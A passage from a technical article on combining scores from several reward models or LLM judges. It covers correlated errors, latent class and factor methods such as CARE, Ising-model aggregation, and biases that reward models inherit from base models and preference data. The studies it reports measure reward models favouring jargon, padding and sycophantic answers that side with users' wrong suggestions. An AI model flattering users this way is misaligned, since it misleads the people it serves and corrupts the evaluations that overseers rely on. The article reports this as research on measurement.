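Spencer builds on Uebersax's 1988 theorem that this kind of error has a predictable direction. Each rater's estimated error rates are never higher than the true ones if two conditions hold. The model's two hidden groups must account for everything the votes have in common, so that knowing the truth as well would not improve a prediction of the votes. And the raters must follow the hidden groups at least as well as a random guesser would. Vacek reached a similar conclusion in 1985 for the design with two tests and two populations. Walter and Irwig summarise that work as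 showing that linked errors generally make the error rates look too low, while the estimated prevalence of the disease can be too high or too low.

The bias isn't always large. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated tests whose errors depended on a further characteristic of the patient, and found little bias even when that characteristic had a moderate effect. In the running example, if the models share the cue on 5% of items, the bias is also small, and the formula gives 72.5% instead of 70%. Measuring every reward model against a single trusted one can be worse than using the formula. According to *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence still does much better than treating one imperfect test as if it were the truth.

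### Why a fourth rater only partly helps

A fourth model brings the count to fifteen facts and nine unknowns, so the votes can now show that the models are not independent, but they seldom show how the errors are linked. The table gives the expected votes of four models in three cases. In the first, the models are independent and each is right 82.1% of the time. In the other two, each is right 70% of the time, and the models either have the shared cue or face the same mix of easy and hard items as before.

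| | Independent | Shared cue | Easy and hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 45.5% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Three against one | 41.5% | 34.1% | 33.6% |
| Two against two | 13.0% | 18.5% | 19.1% |
| Unanimous verdict is right | 99.8% | 79.8% | 90.3% |

A few hundred items would usually be enough to rule out the independent models, which split evenly too rarely to match the votes. A developer would need tens of thousands of items to tell the shared cue from the mixture of easy and hard items, even though a unanimous verdict is wrong about twice as often with the shared cue as with the mixture.

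Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that this is a general problem. By then statisticians had developed several latent class models that allow for linked errors, each assuming a different form of link. Albert and Dodd found that a wrong assumption can bias the estimated error rates, and that with a small number of tests, the usual measures of fit may not reveal which assumption is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of link are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

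Knowing the correct answer for some of the items does help. In later work, summarised by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found that the choice of dependence assumption made little difference to the estimates if a reference diagnosis was available for a small percentage of patients. Ameur and colleagues found the same benefit in simulations of three judges. As the judges' errors became more closely linked, the average error of estimates made without labels rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. When people checked a random 10% of the items, the average error never rose above 1 point.

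### Hard items and expert raters

Dawid and Skene gave each rater one table for all items, an assumption that many later models relax. GLAD, which Jacob Whitehill and colleagues published in 2009, gives each rater an ability a and each item an easiness b, and sets the chance of a correct vote at σ(ab), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater with ability 1 is right 88% of the time on an item with easiness 2 and 52% of the time on one with easiness 0.1. MACE, from 2013, assumes a rater sometimes judges an item properly and sometimes picks a label out of habit, and estimates how often each rater does so.

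These refinements attribute some agreement to easy items rather than to the raters' skill, as Dawid and Skene's model would, and they avoid underrating a rater who happened to get hard items. They also separately estimate how far to trust each verdict. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), Ba, Mancenido and Pan developed a method of this type for panels of judges and used it to select the half of a set of chatbot comparisons on which a panel of 17 judges seemed most reliable. In that half, the majority still contradicted the human verdict 19.5% of the time, compared with 34.3% over the whole set. The Dawid-Skene model's selection had an error rate of 22.2%.

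GLAD can represent difficult items, but not items that most good raters get wrong. Its easiness parameter is always positive, so a rater with any ability has at least an even chance of being right on every item, and at worst the panel is reduced to guessing. If ten reward models all choose a padded answer over a correct one, GLAD will tend to classify the pair as easy. Ba and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own model. They write that its hidden variable is the panel's consensus rather than a "correctness oracle", and that its measure of the panel's uncertainty can stay low when the judges confidently make the same mistake.

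## Can statistics separate true quality from an error that every model shares?

A method that assumes reward models err independently treats their shared errors as evidence of accuracy. Several recent methods drop this assumption and also estimate how the models' errors are correlated, but there is a limit to what any of them can estimate from the models' scores alone.

### A swap that changes no score

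Afrin and Shihab write the score that model j gives to answer a to prompt x as

score = q(x, a) + bⱼ(x) + eⱼ(x, a).

Here q is the answer's true quality, bⱼ is an offset that model j adds to its score for every answer to the prompt, and eⱼ is the model's remaining error on this answer. Each model's remaining errors average zero over the answers a policy might give, because the offset includes any constant error.

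Let h(x, a) be any function that also averages zero over the answers to each prompt. Adding h to the quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves every score unchanged, because the two changes cancel.

Suppose three reward models score two answers to the Berlin Wall question, the padded answer and "1989", as in the table below. Each sum adds the model's offset, the answer's quality and the model's error, in that order.

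| | Score | If the padded answer is better | If "1989" is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, padded answer | 13 | 10 + 2 + 1 | 10 − 2 + 5 |
| Model B, padded answer | 2 | 0 + 2 + 0 | 0 − 2 + 4 |
| Model C, padded answer | 6 | 5 + 2 − 1 | 5 − 2 + 3 |
| Model A, "1989" | 7 | 10 − 2 − 1 | 10 + 2 − 5 |
| Model B, "1989" | −2 | 0 − 2 + 0 | 0 + 2 − 4 |
| Model C, "1989" | 4 | 5 − 2 + 1 | 5 + 2 − 3 |

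The scores are the same in the middle and right-hand columns. In the middle column, the padded answer is better, and the models make small errors that cancel out. In the right-hand column, "1989" is better, and all three models overrate the padded answer by 3 to 5 points.

Adding more prompts would not help, because the same swap works on all of them. If h is a preference for long answers, a world where long answers are better and the models are accurate produces the same scores as a world where long answers are no better and every model is biased towards them. Any correlation, agreement rate or measure of fit calculated from the scores is therefore the same in both worlds. Afrin and Shihab conclude that telling the two worlds apart requires either an anchor (a measurement of quality from outside the ensemble) or an assumption about how the errors behave.

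### What disagreement measures

Developers often treat disagreement within an ensemble as a warning that the score may be wrong. A common measure of disagreement is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. This measure is the same in both columns of the table, even though the average error on the padded answer is 0 in one and 4 in the other.

Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part c and a private part u, all independent of one another, and the models have the same offsets. For k models,

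variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / k

average disagreement = Var(u) × (k − 1) / k.

The second formula does not include the shared variance. If five models have a shared error variance of 4 and a private error variance of 1, their average error has a variance of 4.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. If five other models have no shared error and a private error variance of 10, their disagreement is 8, ten times as high, but their average is more accurate, with an error variance of only 2.

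A developer who discards the answers that models disagree about may throw away cases that are merely difficult and keep the ones where every model is confidently wrong. Studies of trained reward models offer some evidence of this weakness. Afrin and Shihab cite work from 2022 in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving trained ensembles on resampled preference data and used the members' uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label next. This worked no better than choosing at random, and the uncertainty was only weakly related to the models' errors. Gleave and Irving partly attributed these results to the members' similarity, since they all came from one base model.

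Differences between the models still carry some information about bias. Suppose model A adds 1 point for every extra paragraph, model B adds 3, and both are otherwise accurate. Their plain average has a bias of 2 points per paragraph, but 1.5 × A − 0.5 × B has none, because 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = 0. We could therefore remove the bias completely if we knew the two bonuses.

We can tell from the scores only that B's bonus is 2 points larger than A's. The bonuses could be 1 and 3, 0 and 2, or −1 and 1, and each pair implies different values for quality. If they are −1 and 1, the plain average is unbiased. A statistical method's assumptions determine which of these possibilities it returns.

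### Hidden factors

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for combining the scores of language-model judges. The method assumes that a few hidden factors influence the scores. One is quality, and the others are confounders, such as length or style, that affect several judges at once. It also allows for direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model.

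CARE starts from the matrix of covariances between the judges' scores, which measure how the scores vary together, and inverts it to get the precision matrix. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the entry for two judges is zero when their scores are unrelated once we know all the other judges' scores. Direct links between judges fill only a few cells, so their contribution is "sparse". A hidden factor that influences every judge can fill every cell, but it contributes a matrix in which each entry is the product of one number for the row's judge and one for the column's judge. The sum of a few such matrices has "low rank". CARE looks for a sparse matrix S and a low-rank matrix L such that S − L is close to the precision matrix in the data. It then splits L into separate factors, each with loadings that measure how strongly each judge responds to it.

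This last step has many solutions, because different sets of factors can produce the same L. To get a unique solution, Zhao and colleagues assume that the factors are independent, that they differ in strength, and that their loadings are orthogonal. Orthogonal means that if we multiply each judge's loading on quality by its loading on length and add up the products, we get zero.

The assumption holds if some judges respond only to quality and others only to length, or if length raises some judges' scores and lowers others'. It cannot hold if every judge rewards both quality and length, because every product is then positive and the sum cannot be zero. In the example of models A and B, which respond equally to quality, assuming orthogonality gives bonuses of −1 and 1, which implies that the plain average is unbiased. The guarantee therefore excludes the case where all the models share a bias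 in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues prove that small departures from orthogonality do only limited damage. For larger departures, they suggest subtracting the other factors' loadings from the weights. In simulations, this helped when the factors overlapped and did slight harm when they didn't.

The version just described is CARE-SVD. Another version, CARE-Tensor, treats quality and the confounder as yes-or-no variables, which gives four possible states for an answer, good or bad, with or without the confounding feature. The algorithm divides the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them, then averages the products of three scores, one from each group. Products of two scores leave the same ambiguity as before, but under suitable conditions the averages of triple products can be split into contributions from the four states in only one way. This gives estimates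 of how common each state is and what scores the judges typically give in it. The loadings no longer need to be orthogonal, but the groups must be independent once we know the state. Triple products are also useless for normally distributed scores, because their averages are zero after centring.

### When the strongest factor is a bias

Neither version shows which factor is quality. CARE-SVD simply treats the strongest shared factor as quality, and CARE-Tensor uses the same factor to decide which two of its four states are the good ones. Zhao and colleagues argue that quality should cause the most shared variation, while confounders are usually weaker or affect only some judges.

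The strongest factor in the judges' scores is plausibly true quality when the answers range from excellent to terrible. This is less plausible for 64 answers from one policy that are all about equally good but vary a lot in length. The strongest factor therefore depends on the answers as well as the judges.

Zhao and colleagues simulated a case in which the rule fails. They generated three groups of 12 judge scores. In each group, three scores depended only on quality, eight only on a confounder unrelated to quality, and one on both. As they strengthened the confounder, the accuracy of CARE-SVD, majority voting and plain averaging fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, but Zhao and colleagues had given it the correct grouping of the judges. Its triple products separated the bias from the quality, but the researchers still needed a small validation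 set to find out which of the recovered states meant high quality.

They suggest two remedies for cases where the rule might fail. One is an anchor, a small set of human-rated answers. The other, which needs no labels, is to choose the factor whose loadings are spread most evenly over the competent judges. This would reject a quirk of two or three judges, but a bias that sways all the competent judges about equally would pass as easily as quality does.

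The rule did well on real data. Zhao and colleagues tried each recovered factor as "quality" on six datasets with numerical human ratings or other reference scores. The strongest factor gave the most accurate scores on all six, although two of them had no other factor worth trying.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They combined ten language-model judges with two human raters and two simple programs, one of which scored answers by length. CARE-SVD found one factor on which most of the stronger judges had high loadings, and another dominated by the length program. It correctly isolated the planted bias, which affected few of the judges. But the two humans had loadings of only 0.34 on the "quality" factor, lower than those of five of the ten language models, the highest of which was 0.80. Perhaps the humans' ratings were noisier, or the factor may partly reflect a preference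 that the language models share and people don't. The loadings alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### How CARE performed

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public benchmarks with panels drawn from 11 to 20 small and medium-sized judges. CARE-SVD had the smallest average error on all six benchmarks with numerical scores. The largest improvement they report is on UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers rated from 0 to 10, where CARE-SVD's error was 26.8% lower than majority voting's (0.623 versus 0.851). The plain average had an error of 0.686 there, so CARE-SVD improved on it by about 9%. UltraFeedback's reference ratings come partly from GPT-4, so these errors are partly measured against a language model's judgments. Across the six benchmarks, CARE-SVD's improvement on the plain average ranged from 5% for summaries to 33% for restaurant reviews.

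The other six benchmarks asked for a choice, such as which of two answers is better, and one of the two versions of CARE was the most accurate on five of them. On human comparisons of summaries, CARE-Tensor was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the plain average. But the two versions often gave very different results. On the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, CARE-Tensor scored 69.5%, the plain average 63.4% and CARE-SVD 54.3%. A developer without labels would not know which version to trust. Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of each dataset to tune the method's settings, so the reported results did not come from the scores alone.

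A more direct test of shared biases added emojis and decorative formatting to answers without changing their meaning. This moved the plain average of the judges' scores by 0.51 points on a ten-point scale and CARE-SVD's combined score by 0.38. Adding fake citations moved them by 0.33 and 0.23. CARE-SVD therefore removed only about 25–30% of each effect.

CARE-Tensor was also tested on "answers" that consisted only of a stock phrase. A majority of judges accepted "Thought process:" as correct 67% of the time, while CARE-Tensor never did. For the single word "Solution", the rates were 56% and 37%. However, all the answers in this test were wrong, so a method that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

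### Links between pairs of judges

A different approach models the dependence between votes directly. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrowed a model from the physics of magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to point the same way. Each judge gives a yes-or-no vote, coded as 1 or 0. Given the true label, the probability of a particular set of votes is proportional to

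exp( Σ hⱼ Jⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ Jⱼ Jₖ ),

where the first sum runs over the judges and the second over the pairs. The number hⱼ is judge j's own leaning towards "yes". The coupling Wⱼₖ makes it more likely that judges j and k both vote yes if it is positive, and less likely if it is negative. If all the couplings are zero, the votes are conditionally independent and we are back with the Dawid-Skene model.

If the couplings between judges don't depend on the true label, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the judges' overlap. If the couplings do depend on the true label, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence about that label, and no weighted vote can use all of it.

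Ignoring how judges' votes depend on each other can reverse a verdict. In an example from Balasubramanian and colleagues, two judges usually vote alike and a third tends to vote the other way. On one item, the two similar judges split. A rule that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes independence gives a 96.8% probability that the answer is yes, when the correct probability is 3.8%. The example is artificial, since two of its three judges are wrong more often than right.

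Adding judges doesn't always help. Suppose a large panel decides whether comments are toxic, and harmless comments reliably get "toxic" votes from 30% of the judges. For 70% of toxic comments, 90% of the judges vote "toxic". The other 30% contain slang that the judges misread, so only 10% vote "toxic". Each judge is right about two-thirds of the time on toxic comments and 70% of the time on harmless ones. Under a rule that assumes independence, a 10% vote is overwhelming evidence that the comment is harmless, so the rule misses 30% of toxic comments however large the panel. The best rule gets nearly everything right, because only toxic comments get "toxic" votes from about 10% or 90% of the judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that this gap between the two rules can occur in general, even if every judge is better than chance.

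Using this best rule requires already knowing how the votes are distributed for each label. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimate the couplings from unlabelled votes with a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, but say they have not yet extended their proofs to the estimated rule. Their model also needs more judges than Dawid and Skene's. With four judges and separate couplings for each label, there are 21 unknowns, but the votes provide only 15 independent quantities from which to estimate them. With six judges, there are 43 unknowns and 63 such quantities. Even then, the two groups the model finds could reflect a strong bias instead of the true label, as probably happened with the Maryland graduates.

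The experiments used six language-model judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three yes-or-no tasks. The table gives the share of correct verdicts, averaged over 20 runs.

| | Relevance of a passage | Toxicity of a comment | Accuracy of a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Same couplings for both labels | 88% | 77% | 64% |
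| Different couplings for each label | 90% | 79% | 68% |

Modelling the dependence helped on every task and cut the error rate on the relevance task from 18% to 10%. But Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned some settings by hand for the best performance, so a developer with no labels might get worse results.

Letting the couplings differ by label would bring no gain in the usual reward-model comparison. Naming the two answers A and B at random makes the couplings, like the error rates in the Dawid-Skene model, the same whichever answer is better, so the best rule is a weighted vote. If the models are also equally accurate and equally linked, the best rule is a majority vote, and modelling the dependence would lower the developer's confidence in the verdict without changing it.

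### Does reweighting beat the plain average?

Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining the scores of five trained reward models, three built on versions of the small language model DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They had SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, write 32 solutions to each of 320 school mathematics problems, and used each rule to pick one solution per problem. They fitted the rules on 120 problems and tested them on another 120. For 44 of the test problems, at least one of the 32 solutions was correct.

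| Rule for picking a solution | Correct picks out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE-SVD | 11 |
| Plain average | 12 |
| Minimum score | 13 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on how the errors vary together | 13 |

No rule did clearly better or worse than the plain average. With so few problems, CARE-SVD could be anywhere from about six correct picks worse than the average to about four better. There was weak evidence for using several models instead of one. The five-model average picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a typical single model (uncertainty range 0.3 to 5.8 points). It also overstated the winning solution's quality by less, and this benefit was clearer.

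This is a narrow test. Only 3% of SmolLM2's solutions were correct, which left few cases where one rule could do better than another, and mathematics problems may not trigger the style biases that CARE is meant to remove. The test also used only five models, far fewer than the panels Zhao and colleagues used to test CARE. The extra statistics made no measurable difference here. That doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' result, but this test is closer than theirs to how developers use reward models.

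Reweighting the models' scores is also unlikely to help much when every model fully shares an error. If all five models overrate an answer by 2 points, any weighted average of their scores also overrates it by 2 points, because the weights add up to 1. Changing the weights can reduce only the part of a bias that affects some models more than others.

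## What do reward models inherit from a shared base model or shared preference data?

Whether a bias affects one reward model or all of them depends largely on its source. Two likely sources are the base model and the preference data. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Meta's Llama 3 models. Many of the best open reward models were also trained on the same preference dataset, published by the company Skywork.

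Reward models that share a base model and preference data can still give different scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that used the same frozen copy of Google's Gemma 2B and the same preference data, with only the final scoring layers trained separately. On each of four test sets, the variance of the ten scores for one answer averaged more than 4. Some of that variance may come from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores.

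### Freedom or love

Christian and colleagues (2025) asked reward models for the greatest thing ever and got different top answers from two models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The model built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. Across all ten models in the study, the choice of base model explained about 27% of the variance in how much the models' token rankings differed.

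That figure is hard to interpret because models of similar overall quality, as ranked by RewardBench, usually had the same base. The three large Gemma-based models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, the six Llama-based models ranked between 10th and 20th, and a small Gemma-based model ranked 31st. When Christian and colleagues put both leaderboard position and base model into one regression, it explained 80% of the variance, with a weight of 0.69 on leaderboard position and only 0.05 on base model.

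In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the base model's influence more directly. They had the same ten reward models score words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used a dictionary psychologists had compiled of words about agency (pursuing one's own goals, such as "success") and communion (relationships with others, such as "friends"). For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium.

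Among all the tokens that the two model families share, the Llama-based models' top ten still contained more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models' top ten contained 5 communion words and no agency words. The model families also differed when words were grouped using a second dictionary. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

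The same split exists in the language models before anyone turns them into reward models. Christian and colleagues found it in the probabilities that small versions of Llama and Gemma assign to the words, both with and without instruction tuning. They also used a result from RLHF theory to search for the largest differences between the two families. Ideally, RLHF with a reward r changes the starting model's probability p for an answer into a new probability q proportional to p × exp(βr), where β sets the strength of the change. Any two language models therefore imply a reward that would turn one into the other, and that reward is log q − log p, apart from a constant and a scale.

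The plain difference of logarithms gives too much weight to junk. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 5% and Llama gives it 60%. The difference is log 12, or about 2.5. A nonsense token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama scores 6.9, though neither model would ever write it. So the researchers multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

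score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p).

"Freedom" now scores about 0.8 and the nonsense token almost zero. In a comparison of a small Llama with a small Gemma, using real probabilities for the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

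### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. On Skywork's collection of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, then narrowed as the Gemma-based model came to score "choice" more highly and the Llama-based model came to score "families" more highly. The gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

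More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma. In tests on subsets of another collection, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference. Yet a striking gap remained between Llama-based and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and may have preserved its values too.

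The result also depends on which base models are compared. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not shrink during training on Skywork's data, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs from the other collection.

These experiments show a shared leaning, but not necessarily a shared error, since nobody can say whether freedom is greater than love. They also rely mostly on one-word answers, which chatbots rarely give. Malik and colleagues found a smaller effect with ordinary answers. They had three groups of reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. One group was built on Llama, one on Qwen and one on Tulu, which the Allen Institute for AI developed from Llama. Each group ranked answers from its own base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than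 the other groups did, whichever preference data the reward models were trained on. Three Llama-based reward models could therefore agree on an answer partly because Llama wrote it.

### Different base models, same bias

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) found that preference data can give reward models the same bias even when their base models differ. The study used seven base models, including Falcon, Flan-T5 and three versions of Llama. The main data came from the Stanford Human Preferences collection, which pairs Reddit comments and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred.

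After training, each reward model chose between two copies of the same comment. Unlike the reward models described so far, these models read both copies together. One copy began with "I am a woman." and the other with "I am a man." or with nothing added. A model that ignored the added sentence would choose each copy half the time. On legal questions, the model built on Llama 2 7B chose the "woman" copy over the plain one 98.8% of the time and over the "man" copy 90.5% of the time. The bias could also override quality. Adding "I am a woman." to the start of the less popular comment reduced the model's agreement with the upvotes from 79% of pairs to 61%.

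Before this training, each base model had its own pattern of preferences. Flan-T5 strongly preferred "I am white." to "I am hispanic.", for example, and Falcon preferred the reverse. After training, the models all favoured "woman" over "man" and, less consistently, "black" over the other racial labels. (The comparison leaves out the smallest model, which was not very accurate.)

Some of this convergence may come from a change in method, because the researchers asked the untrained models in words which response was better but took a score from the trained ones. A second dataset provides stronger evidence. When the researchers trained the same base models on Anthropic's preference data, in which language models wrote the answers, the bias reversed, and the reward models preferred answers with no added sentence and tended to favour "white" over "black".

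### How a slight tilt becomes a unanimous verdict

A small bias in preference data can still decide many comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested four reward models built on Gemma and Llama, all trained on Skywork's data. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon, and compared the models' choices with the majority vote of three people.

The models' strong preference for lists mostly matched human taste. They disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs for lists, but on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

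In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model that learned exactly this win rate as the effect of jargon would give jargon a bonus of log(0.544 / 0.456), or about 0.18 points. A real difference in quality would usually outweigh that bonus. But if two answers were otherwise equal, ten such models would all score the one with jargon higher, even though annotators chose jargon only slightly more than half the time. For lists, which annotators favored 65.5% of the time, the bonus would be 0.64 points.

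Real models don't follow this calculation exactly, partly because jargon in the training data comes with other features that annotators may like or dislike. But the study found that models rely on such features more than people do. Across the five features tested, the correlation between a response having more of a feature and being chosen averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

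The researchers then added training pairs in which the worse answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. Retraining on these pairs cut the rate at which the models contradicted the human majority by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but the rate for sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. RewardBench scores barely changed. Kumar and colleagues reduced prefix bias in a similar way, by adding copies of the training pairs with randomly chosen prefixes. Both results show that data can weaken a bias, but counterexamples might also weaken a bias that began in the base model.

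### What five reward models had in common

*One Bias After Another* lets readers see which biases persist across different developers, data and base models. Three of its five reward models came from Skywork, which used the same training process on Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen3. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, was also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa.

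| Bias | Shared by all five | Different between models |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Often sided with a user's wrong suggestion on questions they could otherwise get right | Sided with the user on 24% to 63% of these questions |
| Overconfidence | Marked down correct answers that began by admitting doubt | Accuracy fell by 9 to 31 percentage points |
| Length | Accuracy changed when the correct answer was wordier | DeBERTa model rewarded wordiness, the other four penalised it |
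| Answer order | Accuracy depended on where the correct option appeared in a list | DeBERTa model favoured the last option, the other four the first |
| Writing style | Favoured text typical of the language model Qwen2.5-7B | DeBERTa model favoured the style of Llama 2, the three Skywork models penalised it |

Agreement among the five models is least informative when their biases favor the same answer. If one answer is confidently wrong and the other is right but opens with "I'm not entirely sure", all five models are biased toward the wrong one. Agreement on a wordy answer is more informative because the DeBERTa model's length bias is the opposite of the other four's. If all five choose that answer, a shared length bias can't explain it.

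The five reward models' shared preference for Qwen2.5-7B's style is weak, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.37, and it is hard to attribute to their base models because none was built on Qwen2.5-7B. The study suggests that reward models pick up such preferences from preference data full of text by a few popular model families. The reward models also didn't consistently favour the style of their own base model. The larger Qwen-based model's scores correlated more strongly with the style of Llama 3.1 (0.17) than with that of the Qwen model it was built on (0.06). This seems to conflict with the finding of Malik and colleagues, but they ranked answers that each language model had written, while this study measured how typical a text was of one model compared with nine others.

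Sycophancy also varied more with training than with the base model. The two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B sided with the user's wrong suggestion 58% and 31% of the time. Skywork's model on the larger Qwen, which was trained by the same process as the model that scored 31%, did so 24% of the time. Three models are too few to show whether this pattern holds generally.

### Base model or data?

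Christian and colleagues conclude that base models have lasting effects on reward models, while Kumar and colleagues conclude that biases come largely from the data and that different base models end up alike. Both teams found that preference training brought models closer together, so they disagree mainly about how much difference remains afterwards.

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The prefix study's claim of convergence is about which copy a model prefers, but the strength of that preference still varied between models. On legal questions, the gender results were on average 36 percentage points from an even split for the Falcon-based model and 48 for the one built on Flan-T5. The word study measured the size of the gap between models, so it could detect differences even when two models lean the same way.

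What the preference data covers is a more likely explanation for the conflict than how much of it there is. The models trained on Reddit data converged with only on the order of 10,000 pairs per dataset, while Llama and Gemma came close on agency and communion only after about 100,000 pairs. Upvotes on Reddit advice may contain a consistent signal about comments that start with a personal statement, but few preference pairs bear on whether freedom is greater than love. On questions like that, training would do little to change what the base model already favours. Neither team tested this explanation. The training method may matter too, since Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

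Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models, using either Skywork's preference data or a collection made for Tulu, in which GPT-4o chose the preferred answers. The table gives the accuracy of the best reward model for each combination of base model and preference data on three parts of *RewardBench 2*.

| Base model | Preference data | Factual accuracy | Staying on topic | Mathematics |
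|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Tulu | 75% | 76% | 64% |
| Llama 8B | Skywork | 63% | 92% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B | Tulu | 69% | 76% | 65% |
| Qwen 7B | Skywork | 61% | 83% | 72% |
| Tulu 8B | Tulu | 74% | 71% | 62% |
| Tulu 8B | Skywork | 63% | 94% | 61% |

On every base model, switching from Tulu's data to Skywork's made the reward model worse at judging facts and better at spotting answers that stay on topic. This suggests that each dataset produces similar weaknesses in models with different bases, though equal accuracy doesn't prove that two models fail on the same items. In mathematics, the base mattered at least as much as the data. With Skywork's data, the Qwen-based model was 11 points more accurate than the Tulu-based one.

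Two Llama-based reward models may agree because both inherited the same preference from Llama, so a Gemma-based model would be a useful check on them. But if all three were trained on Skywork's data, the Gemma-based model may well share their bias toward jargon. Even models trained on separate datasets may share a bias if the annotators behind those datasets had it.

Reward models can also agree with one another much more than they agree with people. Christian and colleagues compared their ten models with visitors to the website EloEverything, who choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. The models scored more than 7,000 of the site's entries as candidates for the greatest ever. Kendall's τ averaged 0.55 between two models but only 0.29 between a model and the visitors, so two models put a random pair of entries in the same order about 78% of the time, compared with about 65%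 for a model and the visitors. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models on average put it around 320th.

If the models had only the visitors' preferences in common, the τ between two models should be only about 0.12 (assuming roughly normal scores). The rest of their agreement must have another source. Some of it may be legitimate, because the visitors saw pictures, answered a slightly different question and were not a representative sample of the public. Some may come from pretraining shared by all the base models. For a similar question about the best thing ever, all ten reward models tended to give higher scores to words that are more common in English. However, positive words are also more common, and after adjusting for that, the effect was clear in only two of the ten models.

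## How often do models from different makers make the same mistake?

A developer worried about inherited bias can combine models from several companies, hoping that they share neither a base model nor training data. Several studies have measured how often such models still make the same mistakes. Most of these studies tested general language models on exam questions or as judges, so their results are indirect evidence about trained reward models.

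### Two wrong models, one wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests make shared errors easy to count, because two models that both get a question wrong have picked either the same wrong option or different ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the models' answers behind two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the wrong answers matched on questions both got wrong.

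| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong models picked at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Models could easily agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict. Exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and a tempting option would attract models that have nothing else in common.

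Kim and colleagues used a regression to see which pairs of models most often matched, meaning they gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Hugging Face, sharing a company raised the matching rate by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than two average ones. The same step in accuracy added 5 points on Hugging Face. A few pairs from different companies matched almost every time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

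A third test is closer to what reward models do. Twenty language models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each score to get the error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation is an artefact, because both errors are calculated from the same human rating, so any mistake in that rating shifts them in the same direction.

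### A measure that uses probabilities

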